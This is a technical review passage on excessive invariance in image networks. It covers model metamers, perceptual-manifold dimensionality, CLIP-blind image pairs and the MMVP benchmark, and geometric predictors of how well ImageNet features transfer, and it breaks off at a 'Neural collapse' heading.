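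Tramèr and colleagues use a small model to explain how such networks keep 99% accuracy on ordinary digits. Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature of an input is z/2, and its sign determines the right answer. The second feature generally has little to do with z, but in a curated dataset it nearly always equals z. A classifier that uses only the second feature is right almost every time on such data, and no change smaller than 1 can flip its answer. But a change of just over 0.5 to the first feature flips the right answer, while the classifier's answer stays the same. MNIST has features like the second one. For example, the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is a fair guide to whether the digit is an 8, and it remains one after changes of 0.4 per pixel.

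The models tested are now outdated, and MNIST is a very easy task. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved robustness to large changes. For ImageNet, they could only illustrate the problem. In one photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the pixels by the same total distance as random noise that left the bird plainly visible. They measured wrong answers on deliberately altered images and did not test how often such changes occur in ordinary use.

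### Model metamers

Tramèr and colleagues point out that their tradeoff concerns a network's final answers and implies nothing about its earlier layers. They also cite an opposite result by Engstrom and others, who reported that in robust networks it is hard to find two images with nearly the same logits that people label differently. Studying invariance inside a network requires a test that works at any layer.

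*Model metamers* provide one. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to an observer, such as two mixtures of light that match in colour. A model metamer is an input that differs from a reference image but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, developed the test after Feather had introduced the approach with other colleagues in 2019. They start from random noise x′ and adjust its pixels by gradient descent, with the network's weights fixed, to minimise

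‖a(x′) − a(x)‖ / ‖a(x)‖

where a(x) is the vector of activations for the reference image x. A match carries through to every later layer, and so to the network's answer, but earlier layers are free to differ. The researchers kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far better than those of two random training images would, and if the network's decision was the same.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten image networks in the main experiments, recognition fell as the matched layer got deeper and approached chance (1 in 16) at the latest layers. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise. The pattern was the same for two speech networks when people tried to identify a word from 793 options.

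Jacobsen and colleagues identified cross-entropy training as a major cause of excessive invariance. It can't be the only cause, because Feather and colleagues found similar metamers for networks trained without class labels. Those networks had learned to give similar representations to different crops of the same image. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks depend more on shape, didn't help either.

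A noise-like metamer shows that a layer has lost the distinction between a photograph and an image that people cannot name. Tramèr and colleagues' definition would exclude this failure, since the right label for noise is ⊥ (no class). A classifier that sees only clear photographs may make no additional errors as a result. Metamers are therefore better for locating where a network's invariances differ from human ones than for showing how many wrong answers will result.

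Adversarial training made the metamers of image networks easier for people to recognise, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than ordinary photographs. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between adversarial robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which could not be distinguished from chance. Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust, modified versions of AlexNet, an early image network. The version altered to reduce artefacts from shrinking the image between layers had much more recognisable metamers.

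Scores on shifted data did not reliably predict metamer recognisability either. Across 26 image networks, its correlation with robustness was −0.16 on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted photographs, and −0.17 on a benchmark that includes drawings and silhouettes. Neither correlation was statistically significant. A sample of 26 could miss a weak relationship, but these results provide no evidence that a network with good corruption robustness ignores the same changes as people do.

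Passing the metamer test proves little by itself. A network that copied its input would pass, because a photograph's only metamer would be the photograph itself.

### Invariances that belong to one network

Feather and colleagues found that other networks also failed to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers. Much of the invariance therefore seems specific to one trained network, since all the networks would share any invariance that the task required. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) then optimised one image against several networks in turn, so that it had to match the reference in all of them (*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*).

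Metamers matched to a group of four convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters, stayed recognisable at 80% of the networks' depth. Other networks classified these images with an average accuracy of 0.42, compared with less than 0.2 in most of the researchers' earlier experiments. A group of vision transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other from the start, did not produce recognisable metamers. Adversarially trained transformers produced images that looked natural but that other networks often misclassified. The scores come from networks rather than human tests, so they are only indirect evidence about human perception.

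Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, found that models that predict brain activity from images are insensitive to different image changes depending on the architectural family of the image network they use. They fitted 1,280 models, using networks from 15 families, and made 9,000 metamers, each preserving one family's predictions. The error was 0.087 within the family that generated the metamer and 0.413 in other families, on a scale where 0 means unchanged predictions and 1 is the average squared difference between predictions for unrelated images. The usual score for these models measures how accurately they predict brain responses, not which image changes leave their predictions the same.

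Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, applied the approach outside vision, to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as research papers linked by citations. They kept the links, replaced each node's features with random values, and optimised those values to match the first-layer activations that the original features produced. For a standard graph network on the citation dataset Cora, the new features had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to the originals, but 96.4% of the predicted classes stayed the same.

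The number of dimensions partly explains this invariance. If a node's combined input has d features and the layer's *Jacobian*, the matrix of its rates of change with respect to those features, has rank r, then small changes in d − r independent directions leave the output nearly unchanged. A layer with 64 outputs and 1,000 input features has at least 936 such directions. Widening the hidden layer reduced the invariance, as did adversarial training. Changing the links instead of the features preserved only about 80% of predictions, even though the altered graphs were nearly identical to the originals by a standard similarity measure. Xu and colleagues conclude that no metamers of this kind exist for the two networks they tested, but a failed search is weak evidence for that. They also had no human or other oracle to judge whether changing the features had changed the right class, so the study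 shows strong invariance but not how much of it is harmful.

Metamers stay comparatively close to the reference image. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) looked for images that differ as much as possible from the reference while keeping a single output unit's activation near its original value. They measured the difference either in pixels or in the activations of a chosen earlier layer. Their method uses an evolutionary search over images from a generator trained on natural pictures, and does not need the network's gradients.

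Twenty-five people sorted the results into 12 categories. They recognised more of the images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than from a standard one, which agrees with Feather and colleagues, but the advantage shrank with depth. For the robust network, recognition was best when the search changed the pixels and worst when it changed a deep layer's activations. The order was reversed for the standard network. This robust network had been trained against changes limited by their total Euclidean size. When the training limit applied to each pixel separately, the images stayed recognisable at all depths, as judged by other networks rather than people. The generator tends to produce natural-looking pictures, and the search preserved activations only approximately, with an average drop of 34% in one test. These images therefore show only roughly which changes leave a unit's activation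 intact, unlike the exact matches from the invertible network.

### The size of the set a network accepts

All these methods look for particular images that a network fails to separate. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate the extent of the whole set. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as all the images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the probability passes the threshold. They then compute the participation ratio of the samples in pixel space. A high ratio is a sign of invariance, because images can vary in many directions and still receive the same label.

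Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. For a standard network with 94.8% accuracy on ordinary test images and 0% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust network. The pattern was the same on ImageNet. A standard ResNet-50 had a ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs, and more robust networks had lower ratios.

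Salvatore and colleagues argue that faint alterations work so well because the set of "cat" images, for example, spreads in nearly every direction, so almost any picture is close to it. In their simplified geometric model, the expected squared distance from a random image to a d-dimensional set in D dimensions includes a term of (D − d)/6. With D = 3,072, this term is about 510 if d is 10, and 2 if d is 3,060. The measured distances fit this account, since they were larger for networks with lower-dimensional sets. In the most robust networks, a few of the classes with the lowest dimensions produced samples that looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. Almost all the other samples looked like noise.

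Random noise has a participation ratio close to 3,072, and samples that move only a little from their starting points keep most of that variation. The figure of 3,060 is therefore strong evidence that the accepted set comes close to almost any starting point, but weaker evidence about the set's overall shape. Natural photographs are also an incomplete stand-in for the set of images people would accept, because people recognise sketches of cats and cats behind visual noise. Neither point is likely to explain most of the gap between 10 and 3,060.

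Tramèr and colleagues found that more robust networks ignore more of the changes that alter the right answer, while Salvatore and colleagues found that more robust networks accept a narrower range of images. These findings are compatible, despite seeming to conflict, because they concern different parts of the space of images. Tramèr and colleagues examined images close to real digits, where robustness training forces the network to keep its answer. Salvatore and colleagues started from noise, far from any real image, where a standard network accepts many images that no person would.

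The CIFAR-10 scores also count much smaller changes, up to 8/255 (about 0.03) per colour value, which people hardly notice. The clearest failures on MNIST came at 0.3 and 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 32/255 can alter what people see in a CIFAR-10 image, and suggest that defences aimed at that size may be too invariant. A small limit isn't guaranteed to be safe, since their MNIST networks got worse even below 0.1.

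Neither group ran both tests on the same networks, so it is unclear whether today's most robust image classifiers have also become less sensitive to meaningful changes close to real photographs. The two effects can coexist. A digit classifier could reject nearly all noise, and so accept far fewer images as a 3, but still accept one that someone had redrawn from a 3 into a 5.

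## Image-text models that encode different images alike

Model metamers are synthetic, but researchers can find a similar fault in ordinary photographs. They search a large collection for pairs that a network encodes almost identically but people easily tell apart. The best-known such search examined CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a 2021 OpenAI model that many later systems use to process images. CLIP recognises objects well, even in sketches, but often fails to match a picture with the right caption when the captions differ only in direction or number.

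### What captions reward

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and captions into vectors with the same number of dimensions, called *embeddings*. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is their *cosine similarity*, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

The training data are images from the web with the text that accompanied them. In each step, the model compares every image in a batch with every caption. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and caption j, and τ is a scaling constant, the loss for image i is

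−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

A second term does the same for each caption. The loss is low when every image is much closer to its own caption than to the others in the batch.

Captions determine which differences between images are worth encoding. If one caption mentions a dog and the others mention a bridge and a pizza, encoding the dog is enough to match the image to its caption. Encoding the direction the dog faces would help only if captions mentioned it, and they rarely do. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, searched 558,000 image captions for phrases such as "on the left" and "to the right" and found them in 560, or 0.1%. These captions were machine-written for web images and were not CLIP's training data, so the figure is only a rough guide to the captions CLIP learned from.

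CLIP can classify images without training on a benchmark's labels, which is called *zero-shot* classification. The user writes a caption for each class, and the model picks the one closest to the image. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.9% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet for ViT-L-14, a widely used version of CLIP. The model scored 59.6% on ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings of the same classes. It therefore kept about four fifths of its accuracy under a large change of style. It was much less robust on ImageNet-O, another out-of-distribution set, where it scored 32.3% and a smaller CLIP model scored 42.3%. Classifying the images in ImageNet or ImageNet-Sketch doesn't require representing which way an animal is facing.

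### The search for CLIP-blind pairs

In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) began by searching captions for "erroneous agreement", pairs of sentences that CLIP encodes alike although they describe different images. They found 2.1 million such pairs among 616,767 captions, or roughly one in 89,000 of the about 190 billion possible pairs. A search this large can find many failures even if they are rare, so the count alone does not show how often they matter in practice.

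Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, applied the idea to images. They needed an automatic way to tell that two images really differ, and used a second encoder, DINOv2, which learns from images alone. The search had four steps:

1. They took images from ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images, and encoded each one with CLIP ViT-L-14 and with DINOv2.
2. They selected pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, which they call *CLIP-blind pairs*.
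3. They inspected the pairs by eye and described a visible difference that CLIP had apparently missed.
4. They turned that difference into a simple question with two options, such as whether a dog is facing left or right.

The resulting test, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 300 questions about 150 pairs of images. It tests *multimodal models*, which are language models that also accept images. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing scores 25%. A model that gives the same answer for both images in every pair scores zero, even though it gets half the questions right.

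Four volunteers answered an average of 95.7% of the questions correctly, which implies that they got both questions right in at least 91% of the pairs. GPT-4V, OpenAI's multimodal model in late 2023, did so in 38.7% of the pairs. Google's Gemini also did better than random guessing, but the other models did not, including LLaVA-1.5, an open model that uses CLIP's image encoder. Swapping the order of the options or relabelling them changed GPT-4V's score by less than two points, so the format of the questions probably did not cause its low score.

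### Nine patterns, and whether scale helps

Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find patterns in the questions, and it produced nine. They then built a second test, MMVP-VLM, with 15 pairs for each pattern. This test needs no language model because CLIP only has to match two images with two short captions. The table shows the percentage of pairs that models got right. The last column gives the highest score for each pattern among ten CLIP-type models, so its scores come from different models.

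| Pattern | Example of what differs | OpenAI CLIP, 0.4 billion parameters | EVA02, 5 billion | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | Which way a dog faces | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| Presence of specific features | Whether something is in the image | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| State and condition | Whether the ground is wet | 20.0 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Quantity and count | How many objects there are | 20.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
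| Position and relations | Where one object is relative to another | 13.3 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| Colour and appearance | What colour an object is | 53.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Structure and physical characteristics | What shape or parts an object has | 20.0 | 26.7 | 46.7 |
| Text | Which words or symbols appear | 6.7 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | Where the camera was | 13.3 | 33.3 | 53.3 |

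Tong and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data helped with only two patterns, colour and state. This may slightly understate the gains, since the best score for viewpoint rose from 13% to 53%. Each pattern has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes a score by 6.7 percentage points and small differences in the table mean little. The low scores for orientation and text are more convincing, because none of the ten models got more than four of the 15 pairs right on either.

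Model size was not the main factor in the overall score. EVA02 averaged 33.3% over the nine patterns, while SigLIP, a model about a sixth of its size with a different training loss, averaged 37.8%. Both had 82.0% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Higher image resolution didn't consistently help either. OpenAI's CLIP averaged only 19.3%, partly because its own embeddings were used to select the image pairs for the original test.

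The multimodal models tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP. Across the nine patterns, the correlation with CLIP's scores was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, which both use a CLIP encoder. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that these models inherit CLIP's weaknesses. However, the correlations were similar for two closed models from Google, at 0.79 for Bard and 0.72 for Gemini. Some patterns may therefore be hard for models in general, and nine data points are too few to tell which explanation is right.

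### Two repairs from 2025

If CLIP's embedding lacks visual detail, training the image encoder to keep more of it should raise these scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un2CLIP*, did this with unCLIP, an image generator that takes a CLIP embedding and tries to recreate the original picture. Details that the generator gets wrong, such as an animal's direction, are a clue to what the embedding leaves out. They kept the generator fixed and adjusted CLIP's image encoder to reduce the generator's error. In terms of information,

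I(x; E(x)) = H(x) − H(x | E(x))

where x is the image, E(x) its embedding and H a measure of uncertainty. H(x) depends only on the images, so the embedding becomes more informative as it leaves less uncertainty about the picture.

This raised the score on MMVP-VLM from 19.3% to 32.6%, or from 26 to 44 of the 135 pairs, while zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.5% to 62.4%. Li, Zhao and colleagues expected a drop, since encoders tend to do better on classification tests when they keep the features that identify a category and discard the rest. The repaired model did get better at finding the right image for a caption, so detail and accuracy do not always conflict. But the extra detail did not help with every pattern. The model failed all 15 orientation pairs, two more than before.

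Gong and colleagues instead trained CLIP to copy DINOv2's judgements of which images are alike. For two images a and b, their loss includes

[k₁(f(a), f(b)) − k₂(g(a), g(b))]²

where f is CLIP's image encoder, g is DINOv2, and k₁ and k₂ are *kernels*, functions that measure similarity. A second term penalises any movement of CLIP's embeddings away from their original positions, so that they still match the text encoder. This method slightly improved ImageNet accuracy, from 74.9% to 75.5%, but the gain on MMVP-VLM was small, from 17.8% to 20.7%, or four more pairs. (The starting scores differ a little between the two studies although the model is the same.)

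Both groups also put their repaired encoders into LLaVA-1.5. The un2CLIP encoder raised the model's MMVP score from 24.7% to 31.3%. Gong and colleagues' encoder raised it from 23.3% to 24.7%, a gain of two pairs. When Gong and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model, the score reached 34.0%, but they report no MMVP score for the original encoder with the same fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from the encoder.

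### What the second encoder can and cannot show

MMVP contains only image pairs that DINOv2 separates, so it leaves out every pair that DINOv2 confuses, whether or not CLIP confuses it too. A search for pairs that CLIP separates and DINOv2 confuses would presumably find some, so MMVP can expose faults in CLIP but can't show that DINOv2 is the better encoder overall.

Some indirect evidence suggests a weakness in DINOv2. Gong and colleagues compared two versions of LLaVA, one with their repaired CLIP encoder and one with a mixture of CLIP and DINOv2 features. The version with mixed features was better at locating objects, but it scored 18.7% on one test of questions about text in photographs, compared with 50.5% for the version with the repaired encoder. DINOv2 may capture less about written words, or the language model may have had trouble with the mixed features.

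An earlier experiment by Tong and colleagues suggests that the second explanation deserves attention. They trained LLaVA on weighted sums of CLIP and DINOv2 features. The MMVP score rose from 5.5% with CLIP alone to 18.7% with three quarters DINOv2, then fell to 13.4% with DINOv2 alone. The score for following instructions also fell with DINOv2 alone, from 81.8 to 68.5. The researchers had chosen image pairs to which DINOv2 gives clearly different embeddings, but the model with only DINOv2's features still did worse than guessing on MMVP. Separating two images in the encoder is therefore not enough to ensure a correct answer.

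Cosine similarity is also an imperfect measure of lost information. For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. Adding a third coordinate of 5 to every embedding raises the pair's similarity to 25/26, or 0.96, which passes the 0.95 threshold. Yet the difference between the two vectors is unchanged, and a linear probe could still separate them perfectly. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, found that the distribution of cosine similarities does not reliably indicate whether CLIP's training has left the distances between images poorly calibrated. A high similarity justifies testing a pair further but does not establish that the encoder has lost the distinction between the images.

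### The same encoder with a different reader

The most direct way to find where information is lost is to keep the encoder fixed and change the component that uses its output. Li, Koh and Du compared CLIP with multimodal models that use the same CLIP encoder with its weights frozen. The encoder divides an image into 576 patches and outputs a vector for each, plus one for the whole image. CLIP compares only the whole-image vector with the caption, whereas the multimodal models pass the patch vectors to a language model.

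Their main test, What'sUp, uses photographs of household objects in controlled arrangements, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. They also adapted the two MMVP tests so that every model had to match images with captions. They scored the multimodal models by the probability of answering "yes" when asked whether a caption fits. Their MMVP figures therefore can't be compared directly with those of Tong and colleagues.

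| Reader of the frozen CLIP encoder | Left or right, single images | Left or right, pairs | MMVP, pairs | MMVP-VLM, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own comparison with captions | 49.0% | 1.9% | 14.0% | 20.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.6% | 93.2% | 36.0% | 49.6% |
| LLaMA-3-V | 98.1% | 96.1% | 50.0% | 49.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 reduced to one embedding, with the question | 97.1% | 95.1% | 30.0% | 37.8% |
| The same, without the question | 49.5% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 11.9% |
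| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

CLIP chose the right caption for about half the single images but almost never for both images in a pair, which means it usually picked the same caption for both. LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same encoder, got 93.2% of the pairs right, so the patch vectors must contain the information about left and right.

When the researchers trained a version of LLaVA that received only the whole-image vector, it got 8.7% of the pairs right, compared with 68.9% for a version trained in the same way on the patches. Either the whole-image vector has lost the distinction between the paired images, or it holds it in a form that even a language model could not learn to use. Tong and colleagues' finding about CLIP's embedding therefore largely stands, but it doesn't show that the encoder's other vectors have lost these differences too.

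CLIP still got only 1.0% of the pairs right after it was fine-tuned on LLaVA's training data, with extra wrong captions that swapped "left" and "right". Letting the model take the question into account when it encoded the image did help. Li, Koh and Du converted LLaVA into a CLIP-like model that outputs one embedding per image. It got 95.1% of the pairs right when its prompt included the question about left and right, and none when it did not. An embedding computed for a particular question can keep the details needed to answer it, whereas one computed in advance has to serve every possible question. They chose the prompt wording that worked best, so 95.1% is a favourable figure, but wording alone could hardly explain the gap.

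Linear probing gives a similar result for counting. On a benchmark where models count simple objects, Gong and colleagues found that the original CLIP scored 19.4% zero-shot, while a linear probe on its features scored 41.3%. The features therefore contained more information about number than the comparison with captions could use. However, the probe was trained on examples of the task, so part of the gap may come from practice with the format.

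### Errors that remain in multimodal models

LLaVA-1.5, which reads the patch vectors, still got nearly two thirds of the MMVP pairs wrong in Li, Koh and Du's version of the test. Some of these errors arise after the encoder. Li, Koh and Du tried a decoding method that calculates the probability of each next word with and without the image, then favours words that the image makes more likely. Without changing the encoder, this raised LLaVA-1.5's MMVP score by about 6 points, about as much as Tong and colleagues had gained by adding DINOv2.

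In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activations into many features that are easier to interpret, on CLIP's patch vectors. They then examined two MMVP questions that LLaVA-Next, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, had answered wrongly.

For one picture, the model was asked whether a cup was on a surface or on a hand. It answered "surface", although features for gloves were active in the encoder. When the researchers changed the wording to "on a hand with a mitten", it answered correctly, so the useful information had been present. In the other picture, an elderly person was standing with a walker, but the model answered "sitting". Features for wheelchairs and sitting were active, and switching them off changed the answer to "standing", so the encoder had supplied misleading information. These two selected examples show that both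 kinds of error occur, but not which is more common.

The language model can also make up for some faults in the encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) took three models with CLIP encoders and blocked part of the processing that lets image patches exchange information. The language models largely recovered the lost performance. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports a similar benefit over the first two thirds of the language model's layers, where visual information built up on tests of dividing an image into objects. It dropped steeply in the later layers.

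Most of the MMVP results above concern models from 2023 and 2024. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, on a different task. The model sees a marked point on an object in one picture and must choose the matching point from four options in another. The paper compared the model's answers with those obtained directly from its hidden representations, by picking the option whose representation is most similar to the marked point's.

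For parts with common names, such as a bicycle's pedal, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL chose correctly 65.3% of the time when it reasoned in words first, close to the 68.6% from its hidden representations. For parts without a common name, such as the junction of the handlebars and the stem, its answers were right 47.9% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the representations.

The gap was wider for random squiggles. The representations gave the right match 86.1% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the model's direct answers and 37.7% for its answers after written reasoning. On familiar shapes such as stars and circles, all three methods scored above 99%. When the model had no name for a shape, it tended to make up a description, which often led to wrong answers.

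These gaps probably overstate how much information the model leaves unused, because the test of the representations used the best-performing layer and the exact location of each option. The representations were also less accurate for unnamed parts than for named ones, so some of the difference was already present before the model produced an answer.

Still, training that gave the squiggles arbitrary names narrowed the gap considerably. Fine-tuning on the matching task worked even better, and the resulting models relied less on words. These models' bias toward things with names resembles CLIP's bias toward what captions mention, but much of the detail these models missed was available inside the network, and they learned to use it with further training.

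## ImageNet classifiers that score higher and transfer worse

Training on ImageNet rewards features that distinguish its 1,000 classes. Developers often reuse those features for another task, such as identifying aircraft or skin lesions. If a published network comes in two versions, they usually choose the one with the higher ImageNet accuracy, but for many standard architectures, that version's features work less well on the new task.

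### Two sets of weights for one architecture

PyTorch, a neural network library, distributes trained weights for common image architectures, often in two versions, v1 and v2. The v2 weights generally come from a newer training recipe and score higher on ImageNet. Chou and colleagues compared the two versions of 20 architectures. They froze each network, trained linear probes on its penultimate layer for nine other datasets, and measured the probes' test accuracy. The table gives their results for RegNet_X_1_6GF, a convolutional network, and ViT_H_14, a large vision transformer. All figures are percentages except the two geometric measures, which the next part explains.

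| | RegNet v1 | RegNet v2 | ViT v1 | ViT v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.04 | 79.67 | 85.71 | 88.55 |
| Effective dimension, D_eff | 11.35 | 9.19 | 9.89 | 8.32 |
| Effective utility, Ψ_eff | 0.935 | 0.908 | 0.946 | 0.907 |
| Probe: aircraft | 40.37 | 22.99 | 46.91 | 55.17 |
| Probe: cars | 53.96 | 40.46 | 85.48 | 88.88 |
| Probe: flowers | 88.28 | 79.22 | 99.64 | 99.64 |
| Probe: wild species | 39.33 | 32.68 | 59.60 | 69.76 |
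| Probe: food | 72.36 | 68.03 | 95.95 | 95.60 |
| Probe: textures | 68.60 | 67.06 | 77.66 | 79.73 |
| Probe: skin lesions | 79.45 | 78.26 | 83.98 | 84.75 |
| Probe: places | 44.27 | 43.48 | 52.02 | 53.29 |
| Probe: pets | 91.89 | 92.43 | 96.33 | 96.73 |

The newer RegNet weights gained 2.6 points on ImageNet and lost 17.4 on aircraft, where the task is to tell 100 aircraft variants apart. The average over the nine datasets fell from 64.3% to 58.3%. Only the pets score rose, perhaps because ImageNet has many breeds of dog. The transformer's v2 weights, by contrast, did better on seven datasets, tied on flowers and did slightly worse on food.

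The RegNet's v2 features may still contain the information despite their lower probe score, because Chou and colleagues trained every probe with the same settings, which may suit some features better than others. They also fine-tuned whole networks on the flower and car datasets, and the two versions ended at similar accuracy, although v1 sometimes learned faster at the start. The difference therefore mainly affects people who use the features without fine-tuning.

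### Measuring a class as a cloud of points

D_eff and Ψ_eff come from a framework called GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency), which starts from *object manifolds*. If a network processes 50 photographs of goldfinches, it produces 50 activation vectors. The manifold for "goldfinch" consists of those vectors and all their weighted averages.

The framework then measures how easily a flat boundary can separate the clouds. Suppose we project them onto a randomly chosen space with fewer dimensions. If the clouds were far apart and compact, a boundary will usually still exist. The *critical number of neurons*, N_crit, is the smallest number of dimensions at which the clouds remain separable with a probability of at least one half. A low N_crit means that the classes are easy to separate. GLUE gives it as

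N_crit = P · D_eff / (Ψ_eff · (1 + R_eff⁻²))

P is the number of classes. The *effective dimension*, D_eff, is roughly the number of directions in which each cloud varies. The *effective radius*, R_eff, is the size of that variation relative to the cloud's centre. The *effective utility*, Ψ_eff, lies between 0 and 1 and is low when a network has removed variation within classes without making the classes correspondingly easier to separate. Ψ_eff approaches 0 if each cloud shrinks to a point.

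These measures give more weight to the points that matter for drawing a boundary, whereas the participation ratio treats all the points in a cloud equally. GLUE draws many random directions and, for each one, finds the point in each cloud that most constrains the boundary.

For two classes with a radius of 1, the formula reduces to D_eff / Ψ_eff, which is 12.1 for RegNet v1 and 10.1 for v2. The radius of 1 is only an illustration, because the published table does not list R_eff. If the radii are similar, ImageNet's classes are easier to separate in the v2 features. That fits v2's higher accuracy, and it is also why the measure can give an early warning. Chou and colleagues read a low D_eff as a sign that the network relies on fewer features, and a low Ψ_eff as a sign that it has compressed its classes more than separating them requires.

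ImageNet, for example, puts all airliners in one class, so a network can score well by responding to wings and a fuselage. The number of cabin windows does not affect the ImageNet label, but it may help to tell one airliner from another. A network that compresses the airliner class could lose such details without lowering its ImageNet score, as encoder A did with grades 5 to 9. This explanation is a hypothesis, because Chou and colleagues measured the geometry but did not identify the lost features.

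### The CIFAR-10 sweep

The idea of using geometry to choose between weights came from a controlled experiment with smaller networks. Chou and colleagues trained several architectures from scratch on CIFAR-10, using two optimisers. For each pairing of architecture and optimiser, they tried four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. All the networks had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. The researchers then trained probes on the frozen features to classify CIFAR-100 images and, in some experiments, shrunken ImageNet images.

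Networks with almost the same test accuracy could differ widely in probe accuracy. D_eff, Ψ_eff and the average participation ratio of the individual classes predicted these differences across architectures, optimisers and network sizes, and lower values went with worse transfer. The share of active units, the correlations between units and measures based on the network's confidence were weak or inconsistent predictors. The geometric measures predicted transfer about equally well when computed on training images, so a developer can calculate them without data from the new task.

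This rule applies only to networks of comparable accuracy. Untrained networks also have very high-dimensional representations and transfer poorly, so high dimensionality is a sign of good transfer only once a network has learned its original task.

Tests on images corrupted by noise, fog or pixelation would not have revealed the worse transfer, because ordinary accuracy was the best predictor of scores on those images. A developer who ranked the networks by each score would usually have found that the two rankings agreed.

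Chou and colleagues report no corruption scores for the PyTorch weights, so it is unclear whether the v2 versions in their table are also more robust. An older comparison of ImageNet networks suggests that such scores would not have shown most of the difference in transfer. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that the choice of training loss affected out-of-distribution accuracy much less than it affected linear transfer accuracy. The paper also cites evidence that label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct class, makes features transfer worse. Chou and colleagues give label smoothing as an example of what may distinguish the v2 recipes.

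### How often the geometry picks the better weights

For the PyTorch weights, Chou and colleagues predicted that the version with higher D_eff and higher Ψ_eff would transfer better. They made a prediction only if each gap was larger than the sum of the two standard errors. In the text of their paper, they report predictions for 15 architectures, 14 favouring v1 and one favouring v2. Their table lists only 14 architectures, with 13 predictions favouring v1. The reported total of 126 comparisons matches the table, since it equals 14 architectures times nine datasets.

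The predictions were right in 92 of the 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37.22% of the time, which is worse than chance. That percentage equals 67 out of 180, and all 20 architectures together have 180 comparisons, so the two rates probably come from different sets of comparisons. On the 126 comparisons in the table, choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right 40 times, or 32%.

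These totals are better evidence against ImageNet accuracy as a predictor of transfer than for GLUE. v2 always has the higher ImageNet accuracy, so always choosing the less accurate model, v1, would be right in 85 of the 126 comparisons. The geometric rule differs from that policy for only one architecture, Wide ResNet-50-2, where v2 had the higher D_eff and Ψ_eff and transferred better on eight of the nine datasets. That result is encouraging, but this one architecture accounts for the rule's whole lead of seven comparisons. Several other geometric measures did about as well, with success rates between 62% and 76%.

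The comparisons are also far from independent, since each pair of weights contributes nine of them and many v2 versions probably share parts of a training recipe. The CIFAR-10 sweep is stronger evidence that the geometry is informative, because it varied the training settings systematically.

The rule was right in only 12 of 27 comparisons for transformers, against 80 of 99 for other architectures. Among the transformers, it was right in seven of nine comparisons for ViT_B_16, four of nine for ViT_L_16 and one of nine for ViT_H_14. The transformer pairs also differ from the rest because the researchers used weights labelled "linear" for v1 and "end-to-end" for v2. The names indicate that the linear weights have an ImageNet classifier on top of a fixed encoder, while for the end-to-end weights the encoder was also trained on ImageNet. The encoder had already been trained on other images, so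 these pairs test the effect of additional training more than a change of recipe. In ViT_H_14, that training lowered D_eff and improved most of the transfer scores, which the hypothesis of overspecialised features does not explain.

### Neural collapse

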